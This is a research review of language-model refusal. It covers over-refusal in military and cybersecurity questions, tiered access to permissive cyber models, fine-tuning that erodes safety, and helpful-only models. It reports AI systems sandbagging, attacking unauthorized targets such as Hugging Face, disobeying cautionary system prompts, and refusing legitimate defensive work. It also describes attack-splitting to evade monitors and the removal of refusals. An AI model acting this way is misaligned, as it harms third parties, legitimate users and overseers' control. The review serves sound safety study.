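The DPO loss compares only the two responses in each pair. If both are answers, the loss does not directly reward the model for refusing less. Refusals might still become rarer or more common as a side effect. The general pairs could also have this effect, since Tulu refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on its own preference data. Without a refusal test before and after DPO, we cannot tell how it affected refusals in SALUTE.

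Only training on the third type of data directly tests the claim that preference data from a field reduces refusals in that field. Neither EdgeRunner nor SALUTE used this type, although similar data has reduced over-refusal of harmless questions outside the military. EdgeRunner already has much of what it would need for the test. It could pair gpt-oss-20b's refusals of some of the AI variations with expert answers, train on those pairs, and test the model on veterans' questions that none of those variations were based on. Training a second copy on the same number of non-military pairs would show whether the military subject matter made a difference.

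### Near-zero refusal on military law

A military subject does not by itself make models refuse. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They screened the questions to avoid violence, so that alarming words would not trigger refusals. Six models refused between 0.4% and 1.7% of the questions, and the other 15 refused none.

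GPT-5 Mini refused none of these questions and got about 94% right, but what appears to be the same model refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest refusal rate in ARMOR, with seven refusals, yet was the most willing public model on the veterans' questions. This reversal would be unexpected if each model had a single general tendency to refuse.

Seven refusals are too few to conclude much about DeepSeek, and some may have been formatting mistakes, since Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal. The result for GPT-5 Mini is much harder to dismiss. Its refusals seem to depend on how dangerous a request sounds rather than on whether it concerns the military.

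The few refusals in ARMOR also seemed to have different triggers. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire, possibly because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen3 Next 80B refused questions about the law of neutrality, and Johns and colleagues attribute these refusals to political sensitivity. Training a model on military data to ignore alarming vocabulary might therefore not reduce its refusals of questions about neutral states.

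ARMOR probably underestimates how often models refuse military questions in practice. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, so the set leaves out anything they would have declined to write. ARMOR also reports results for a "Mistral Small 24B" that refused nothing. This is little evidence of how often EdgeRunner Medium refused before its domain training, because the paper does not identify the Mistral version and most other models refused nothing either.

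### Starting again without the safety data

FitzGerald and colleagues regard removing refusals directly as a stopgap. They conclude that a model can avoid all refusals and reach the best possible military performance only if developers redo all of its post-training, and perhaps the later part of pretraining, without "safety data". They have not built a model this way.

Removing every safety example from post-training might still leave a model that refuses some questions about bombs, because base models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. The proposal also does not include the much cheaper option of training an existing model on the questions it refuses, which the researchers did not test.

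They write that many existing safety behaviours "can and should be preserved" in military models, and that developers should remove only the ones that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. Their list of common safety categories includes harassment, sexual material, deception, impersonation and the exposure of personal information, but they do not specify which of these should stay. They also want developers to protect the resulting models with strong security and keep them away from children and other vulnerable people. Johns and colleagues similarly want military models to keep refusing prohibited requests while answering lawful ones.

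Such a selective approach works only if military refusals can be reduced separately from others. Direct removal reduced both. By the time EdgeRunner 20B answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, its refusal rate on a separate set of harmful, non-military requests had fallen from about 95% to 57%. Preference pairs built only from legitimate military questions might preserve more of the non-military refusals. Giving only vetted users a model with a lower refusal threshold, as some developers do in cybersecurity, might also preserve more of them.

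## Cybersecurity: lower refusal thresholds for verified defenders

Network defenders have much the same problem as soldiers, because they need to discuss attacks to stop them. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart uses the same words as someone who wants to write it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants refuse defenders' requests.

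Their 2,390 requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professionals try to break in. All the requests were therefore legitimate. The students wrote them because they needed help, whereas the veterans chose military questions likely to provoke refusals. Of the three 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures count generic replies with no usable detail as refusals.

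| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

The highest refusal rates may come from small groups of requests. Task type barely helped predict whether a model would refuse (0.569, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and it would probably have helped more if many requests had been about hardening or malware.

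### Alarming words and claims of authorization

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues used a keyword search to sort different requests into these two groups, which they call semantically equivalent. But a request that mentions a payload is probably more sensitive to begin with. The published rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such terms and that those requests account for roughly an eighth of the refusals, so most refusals must have some other cause.

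The researchers got much better predictions from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A classifier that used embeddings scored 0.827, while one that used only alarming terms and claims of authorization scored 0.572. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones. Embeddings also reflect wording, so it is hard to separate its influence from that of meaning. Either influence is consistent with Xue and colleagues' finding that models learn to associate harmless details with refusal.

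Students who said they were authorized, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team", were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% compared with 11.6%). This may be because they mentioned authorization mainly when making sensitive requests. To check, the researchers removed the claim from refused requests, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim itself led to refusals, but if they resubmitted only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Requests with both an alarming term and a claim of authorization had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published figures imply only about ten such requests.

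Lack of skill is a poor explanation for this pattern. Deleting a sentence about the blue team would not enable a model to analyse malware it otherwise couldn't. Claude also refused about three times as often as Llama, though it was not the weaker programmer. The evidence is less clear for the generic replies, because the researchers did not grade the answers, and a model may also give vague advice when it is unable to be specific.

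Campbell and colleagues recommend further post-training in which models learn from over-refusals. This is close to the popular proposal to reduce refusals with preference data from cybersecurity, but they did not test it.

### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme in February 2026 that placed fewer restrictions on security work for individuals who verified their identity. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across leading models.

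Some of the refusals were fairly new. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company began safety training specific to cybersecurity with GPT-5.2 and expanded its safeguards in the next two models. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. The model also gained new abilities, such as helping users work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Only customers in the highest tiers could use the model.

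GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

| Access | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Nothing; standard safeguards apply | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Classifiers block fewer requests from verified defenders | Code review, malware analysis, checking that a fix works |
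| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The model is more permissive, with stricter checks on users | Authorized simulated attacks |

A classifier is a separate system that screens requests or replies and can block an answer the model would have given. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several such layers on top of the model's training. Some classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and other systems check for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The middle tier relaxes the classifiers and appears to leave the model itself unchanged, while the Cyber models are also trained differently.

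OpenAI illustrates the tiers with a published flaw in a popular web programming tool. When a user asked for working attack code to test a fix, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a scanner and other defensive help, or a classifier flagged the chat. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the code but declined to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and reported that it had broken into a local test service. Even for vetted defenders, the safeguards block credential theft, hiding an intrusion, keeping access to a compromised system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

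### Classifiers and training measured separately

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers: Daybreak Blue for general models with relaxed safeguards and Daybreak Red for specialist models. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or combining several flaws into one attack.

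| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers changed the result by half a percentage point, while retraining the model changed it by 93 points, so nearly all of the refusal on these requests came from the model. The classifiers probably matter more in everyday defensive work, because OpenAI designed this test to show what the Cyber model adds. The company says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users.

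Sol already had much of the skill these requests required. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete attack, Sol with Daybreak Blue access did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. Yet it completed only 2% of the advanced requests, perhaps because those looked less like a controlled exercise. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on an easier test of the same kind. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports.

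Retraining raised completion from 2% to 95%, while scores rose on some ability tests and fell on others. This is strong evidence for the fourth claim, that refusal does not reflect missing ability, at least for this model and this kind of request. The completion test doesn't grade the answers, so the evidence also depends on the ability tests.

### Willingness and ability trained together

The OpenAI models are much weaker evidence for the third claim, that preference data from a field reduces refusal in that field. OpenAI says it trained the models to refuse less, but it has not published the training data or said whether it used preference pairs. Supervised examples, reinforcement learning, or leaving out some of the earlier safety training could each have produced the same completion rates.

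OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber both to have new abilities and to be more willing. The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber comes closer to a change in willingness alone, since OpenAI "primarily trained" it to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in ability. However, the published completion rates don't include ordinary GPT-5.5, so there is no baseline. OpenAI had also updated the model by the time it reported the 57.3%, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) noted in June.

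OpenAI has shown that a developer can sharply lower a deployed model's refusal threshold in one field without an obvious loss of skill in that field. The August announcement does not include refusal rates for other subjects, so the threshold may have fallen there too.

The latest version is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company trained it to attack only targets that a researcher has authorized. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI's new test gives the model a hard assignment alongside easy targets that it is not supposed to attack. With no safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This kind of restraint matters more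 when a model is made more willing to attack, and a completion rate doesn't measure it.

Developers can also make a model stricter for particular users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its general model from September, so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from people flagged as high risk. Other developers also vet users to decide who gets access. Riley reports that Google gave a new model to vetted defenders first and that Anthropic rebuilt its verification programme around three tiers.

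### The case for refusing

Calling these refusals a bias assumes that the models should have answered. A developer can argue that refusing is a sensible policy when a defender and an attacker would type the same request and the model has no information to distinguish them.

The finding about authorization looks less perverse from this point of view. Suppose that 1% of the people who make a certain request are attackers, and that half of the attackers claim to be authorized but only 5% of the defenders do. The claim would then raise the chance that someone is an attacker from 1% to about 9%, so more suspicion would be justified, even though about 91% of the people making the claim would be honest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers use them. Whether a 9% chance justifies refusing depends on how much harm the answer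 could do and how much the defenders need it.

The possible harm has grown. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the two models on a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke in without human help in every completed run. Because these are general models, the safeguards are a large part of what prevents members of the public from using them for serious attacks.

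Campbell and colleagues object that attackers can use unrestricted models, so refusals mostly hurt defenders. That is a good argument for requests that any model can handle, but it is weaker for the most difficult attacks, because a slightly older model may not be good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every attempt on the same network.

Verified access avoids part of this dispute by checking authorization outside the conversation. Anyone can type that they are on the blue team, but it is harder to pass an identity check, sign a legal statement and accept monitoring. These requirements exclude legitimate users who can't or won't complete them, possibly including students like those in the competition.

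### Five dimensions of a request

A developer with verified users still has to decide which requests to refuse. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging requests by their technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose. Most of these researchers work at Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-6 Cyber.

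In one of their examples, a user asks an AI agent to search a company's cloud storage for files that appear to contain passwords, download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused when an introduction made the purpose sound malicious, but complied with the same request when the introduction was different. Security experts rated the request itself on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating |
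|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the reply would contain | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the reply could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Low |

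The possible harm of a reply depends on how much it raises an attacker's chance of success and how much damage a successful attack would do. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the reply raises that chance, since it matters more if the attacker could not have managed without it. The value to defenders depends on how much each reply helps them and how often they need one. Complexity affects both harm and value, because an expert answer helps inexperienced attackers and defenders alike.

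The scale for contribution resembles how OpenAI separates its tiers. Checking a program for common security flaws contributes little to an attack, writing code to exploit them contributes meaningfully, and finding targets and running the code against them is close to a complete attack. By the same standards, many refusals in the student competition look like mistakes. Linder and colleagues give tightening a company's access permissions as an example of negligible risk. This is ordinary system hardening, the task models refused most.

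The framework doesn't say how to weigh the ratings against each other, so two companies could agree on all five and still set different thresholds. The ratings are expert judgements, although Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement about contribution. An attacker can split an attack into small, innocent-looking steps to evade any method that judges one request at a time, so the researchers also want controls that examine many requests together.

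Developers usually write a refusal policy first and then produce training data that follows it. They could therefore use ratings like these to choose the favoured response in each preference pair, preferring answers for system hardening and refusals for nearly complete attacks.

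## How far training against refusal spreads

GPT-5.6-Cyber is more willing to carry out cybersecurity requests. If refusal is one general preference, the model should also have become more willing to help with fraud or weapons, but OpenAI did not report whether it did. Studies of smaller models have found that training often reduces refusals in areas it wasn't meant to affect, sometimes when the training had nothing to do with refusal.

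### Refusals lost to harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early report of this effect. In its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

Fine-tuning on data from a specialist field can also reduce refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) reports on a three-billion-parameter Llama assistant fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on one test and from 96.0% to 81.5% on another, and it began to answer questions about making illegal substances. Its score on a medical exam hardly changed (52.5% before, 50.6% after), so the model gained no measurable medical knowledge.

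Customer-support data had an even larger effect on chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained the models on 5,000 pairs of real messages about bookings, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%. The effect was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details, which some models repeated in answers to unrelated philosophical questions.

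Every hotel-booking example shows an assistant doing what someone asked, so training on these examples could weaken a model's general preference for withholding help, even though none of them teaches it to help criminals. Alternatively, refusal may be a fragile behaviour that almost any further training disturbs. If the preference weakens, compliance should always increase, whereas a disturbance could make refusals more or less frequent.

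Fine-tuning on harmless examples has both reduced and increased refusals. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages, fine-tuned six small models on each version, and tested them on 440 harmful prompts. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model often complied with twice as many as before. After training in Portuguese, a larger Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese, but training in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer in English. The smallest Qwen model also complied with fewer harmful prompts after training in most languages, but it complied with fewer harmless requests too, so the training may simply have damaged it.

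Medical training is similarly unpredictable. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, gave unsafe responses to 61.2% of risky medical questions, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Another medical version of the same model did so for only 4.8%. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, UltraMedical training consistently improved safety, while three other medical model families became less safe. The two studies used different tests, so the same training can apparently make a model safer when controlling a robot but less safe when answering medical questions.

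The data used for safety training may also affect how well refusals survive later training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 2 model safety training, after which it answered 3.3% of harmful requests harmfully. Further training on Alpaca raised this to 32.3%, and on summaries of chat messages to 29.7%. The rise tended to be larger, by up to 10.33 percentage points, when the safety examples resembled the later training data. In one comparison, however, randomly selected safety examples did worst.

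Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent. Small differences between such figures therefore deserve some caution, though a fall from 87% to 57% is hard to dismiss as noise.

### Six training methods on the same data

Most of these studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether preference training has the same side effect. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods, including DPO, while keeping the data and other settings fixed. They trained models on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity, then sent them harmful requests, reworded in five ways meant to get round refusals, and counted how often the models gave harmful answers.

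With only 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of method made little difference to the rate of harmful answers. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the rate had increased most with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least with ORPO, which trains the model to imitate the preferred reply and to favour it over the rejected one. But ORPO also made the model less capable. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ORPO gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time and solved 60.0% of the problems. The figures were 9.3% and 73.5% with a variant of supervised fine-tuning in which some training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour.

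The effect is much smaller when averaged over all amounts of training. This table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for the same Llama model. "Penalty for drift" means fine-tuning with a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

| Training method | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
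| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Penalty for drift | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The margins of error are between one and two points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. In mathematics, the penalty for drift has the worst average, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as protective. Their conclusion depends on the longest training runs, where the differences were larger.

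The DPO result counts against using preference data to reduce refusals in one field. Vennemeyer and colleagues discouraged harmful answers by including unsafe replies among the rejected responses, but the model still became easier to trick as training continued. They suggest that DPO constrains the model too little because it compares two replies without requiring the model to imitate either. The DPO formula in their paper also omits the reference model, which normally limits how far the model drifts from its original behavior. If their experiment omitted it too, standard DPO might do less damage.

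### Restoring the lost refusals

If fine-tuning only weakens refusals, it should be possible to strengthen them again using the original model. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues tried this in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), using five public models that other developers had adapted to medicine, law or finance. They first found the original model's refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. They then adjusted the adapted model's parameters so that this pattern would be stronger when a request looked harmful.

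| Adapted model | General harmful requests answered, before repair | Harmful requests in its own field answered, before repair | The same, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The repair restored refusals in medicine, law and finance without using examples from any of these fields, though only slightly in the financial Llama model. This is good evidence that refusals in the three fields depend partly on a shared mechanism.

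The refusal mechanism had also survived the domain training. In the medical Llama model, the refusal signal was about a quarter weaker than in the original, mostly because of changes in earlier layers. In a preliminary test, strengthening the original model's refusal direction cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the direction Chhabra and colleagues extracted from the adapted model cut it only to 25%. Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1 likewise suggests that training can hide refusals without erasing them, because its political refusals returned after quantization.

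The table compares the adapted models before and after repair but omits the original assistants, so it does not show how much the domain training reduced refusals. All three Llama models still refused every general harmful request when asked plainly. The automated attack still succeeded against the repaired legal model 43% of the time and the repaired financial model 47% of the time. Chhabra and colleagues report almost no added over-refusal, with changes between −0.8 and +1.3 points, but they measured it on everyday instructions, which are an easier test than harmless questions that sound dangerous.

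Repairs can also do harm. When *SafeTune* applied one at full strength to its medical model, refusals of harmful requests fell to 13.5% and the medical exam score fell to 20.7%. Evidently, refusal and ability are not stored separately enough for one to be adjusted freely without affecting the other.

### Training against refusal in a single field

Training on harmless data is an indirect test because nobody was trying to change refusals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) deliberately reduced refusals in one field and measured the effect in seven. They used a method related to DPO on two 7-billion-parameter assistants. These are their results for Mistral, where "general safety" covers requests from several collections of harmful prompts.

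| Prompts refused (%) | Before | After training on cybersecurity | After training on general safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| General safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 |
| Harmless questions from XSTest | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 |

The cybersecurity training removed about 91% of cybersecurity refusals, a third of general safety refusals and almost none of the refusals about bias or privacy. It spread even less in Qwen2.5, where general safety refusals fell only from 98% to 91%. Training on general safety spread much further. In both models, it removed a larger share of cybersecurity refusals than of general safety refusals.

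The results fit a broad tendency to refuse harmful requests, with narrower habits for particular subjects that training can change without disturbing the rest. If refusal were a single preference, the effects of training would have spread equally in both directions, and if it consisted of wholly separate habits, they would not have spread at all. Mushtaq and colleagues found some support for this inside the Mistral model. Its internal activity for cybersecurity mainly resembled its activity for general safety, which overlapped with activity for every other field. However, they intervened on only two fields, and some of the spread may reflect how broad the "general safety" prompts were.

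Over-refusal barely changed after the cybersecurity training, and if anything rose slightly. Lowering refusals in one technical field could therefore leave an assistant just as reluctant to answer harmless questions elsewhere. Mistral's score on a broad exam also barely changed, falling from 59.7% to 59.4%.

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the general safety training with added examples of refusals from the other fields. This brought Mistral's refusals back up to 69.5% in cybersecurity but only to 56.5% on bias. A developer can therefore protect some refusals by including examples of them in the training data, as Microsoft may have done when it added safety examples to its version of R1.

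*Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on emotional support conversations and then stopped respecting people's privacy in unrelated situations. Standard tests of safety and ability did not reveal the change, so anyone who checks only refusals of harmful requests after domain training could miss a loss like this.

### Models trained to refuse nothing

The broadest test is of helpful-only models, which developers train to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers need these models to check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because an ordinary assistant's refusals would hide its ability. Researchers may also need them for sensitive work that an ordinary assistant might resist, such as training a new model to have different values.

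*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research training programme MATS, examined five such models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and a Qwen3.5 model whose refusals someone had removed directly. None of the five behaved like an otherwise ordinary assistant that answers everything, which is how they should behave if refusal were a single removable preference.

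| What the researchers looked for | Where they found it |
|---|---|
| Remaining refusals of harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5, and to some extent Opus 4.5 |
| Regret when asked about a harmful answer | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 |
| Harmful answers despite an instruction to refuse them | Most of the models |
| Broader misaligned behaviour | Jinx, Qwen3.5 and, more rarely, Sonnet 4 |
| Agreement with users' delusions | All except Sonnet 4.5 |

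Sonnet 4.5 could therefore refuse one harmful request, answer another, and then call its own answer inappropriate. Its training had changed how it responded to many requests but not how it talked about them afterwards. The compliance therefore looks more superficial than the original restraint, at least in this model.

The weak response to instructions is a separate problem, because a developer who lowers a model's default caution would still want a careful system prompt to be able to raise it. Most of the helpful-only models obeyed other system prompts but kept helping with harmful requests when a prompt explicitly told them not to. The researchers suggest that such models may have broken refusal mechanisms and are not simply following instructions.

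Training against refusal also changed behaviour that has little to do with refusal. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to ordinary questions and expressed a wish for world domination. Sonnet 4 mostly wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better, a milder and more understandable extension of the training. Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on arithmetic more often than the ordinary version when a good score would have conflicted with a goal it had been given. The ordinary version often recognised this test as an evaluation, so part of the difference may come from its suspicion rather than its honesty.

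### Was the compliance data responsible?

Most of these models had no public account of their training, so the researchers trained their own. They took Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models that already behaved as ordinary assistants and trained them on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics to preserve their abilities. The resulting models had many of the same problems. They often expressed regret, agreed too readily with users and ignored instructions to be careful. Signs of misalignment generally increased as training went on.

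To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low, and they saw no egregious misalignment. This is good evidence that the content of the examples mattered. However, the controls covered only supervised fine-tuning, while the full training also included reinforcement learning.

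Other experiments have mostly found similar results. OpenAI found that training a model to give wrong answers in a narrow field made it misaligned more broadly, but training it to give correct answers did not. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), training on harmful medical advice raised compliance with harmful requests far more than training on correct advice. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it.

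*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on some harmless data written by people increased misalignment in a model that was already helpful-only. The model, OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training, and the highest rates in these experiments were about three times that. The researchers did not establish whether other models would react the same way. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that long training on correct mathematics made a Llama model match manipulative and narcissistic answers more often, though short training had little effect.

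The harmless controls also seem to conflict with the loss of refusals after medical or customer-support training. The amount of training could explain this, since Vennemeyer and colleagues saw little difference between methods until the training runs were fairly long. The choice of model could also explain it, because the controls used larger or more capable models than most of the domain studies. Nobody has run the booking messages and the helpful-only controls on the same model, which would be the simplest way to find out.

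### From English to Chinese, and from refusal to propaganda

The best evidence for a general disposition to refuse comes from the Qwen models that the researchers trained themselves. The simplest training was entirely in English and did not target political censorship. Afterwards, the models refused fewer politically sensitive questions even in Chinese, and some also gave less slanted answers. They also complied with most other harmful requests in Chinese. If the models had learned a separate habit of refusal for each subject, the effect would not be expected to spread across languages and kinds of refusal.

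The existing helpful-only models complicate this. Figures that one of the researchers later provided separate refusals from answers that followed the Chinese government's line.

| Model, with reasoning | Politically sensitive questions refused | Answers that followed the official line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original | 21.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5, refusals removed directly | 0% | 96.5% |
| Jinx | 5.0% | 50.0% |

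Removing the refusals from Qwen3.5 did not make it more informative about these subjects. It seems to have answered with propaganda where it had previously refused. The comparison does not show what the model knew, but other Qwen models gave correct facts about similar subjects after gentler training, so lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason.

Jinx still refused a few of these questions, although its developers had trained it to comply with everything. There is no matching figure for Qwen3-32B, the model Jinx was built from, so it is unclear whether that training explains Jinx's lower rate of slanted answers.

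The researchers also trained several base models, which had never been assistants, only on worked mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests, even though no training example showed a refusal. Other researchers similarly found that base models can refuse requests before any safety training.

Training against refusal often produced more misalignment when it started from a base model than when it started from an ordinary assistant. Perhaps an assistant's earlier training in honesty and helpfulness limits what else changes when it is trained not to refuse, although the researchers do not offer a tested explanation.

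### Training a character

The most effective approach gave the model a consistent account of what it was supposed to be. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document describing a helpful-only assistant and the reasons for its behaviour. They added conversations about these principles to the training data, and also trained some versions on invented documents based on the constitution.

These models still complied with harmful requests, but they showed less misalignment and seldom expressed regret. They were better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers. When asked whether it tried to refuse harmful requests, one version of Haiku sometimes said yes but attributed this to developers' instructions, while a version trained only to comply described refusing as part of its own values.

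Training against refusals alone may leave a model describing itself as a careful assistant while doing things such an assistant would not do. Training might resolve this inconsistency by making the model more like a character who would willingly help with anything, possibly a malicious character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives this idea some support. It describes internal features linked to misaligned characters that became more active after training on bad advice and helped cause the harmful behaviour. A constitution gives the model another explanation for its compliance.

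On this view, refusal is partly an expression of a broader character, and removing it is more like changing that character than deleting one preference. That would explain why removing it also affects regret, obedience and political answers. It also fits a loss of warmth the researchers noticed. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else, ordinary assistants almost always expressed sympathy, but many helpful-only models just answered the question. Adding a request for compassion to the system prompt partly restored the sympathy.

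After character training, the models still often agreed with delusions, even though some of the training was meant to prevent this. Models trained on invented documents deliberately underperformed more often than the other models, and sometimes described themselves as ordinary, harmless assistants. They also behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first.

The constitution contained specific guidance on obeying careful system prompts and on answering questions about China, so better results on those points do not prove that a coherent character spreads to new situations by itself. Some of the benefit may come from training on more kinds of behaviour. The researchers concede that a simple training signal does not produce such behaviours by itself and that developers have to specify them. In these experiments, even a model meant to refuse nothing needed separate guidance about when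 it should still say no, which suggests that refusal is not a single preference that a developer can lower once and expect sensible behaviour everywhere else.
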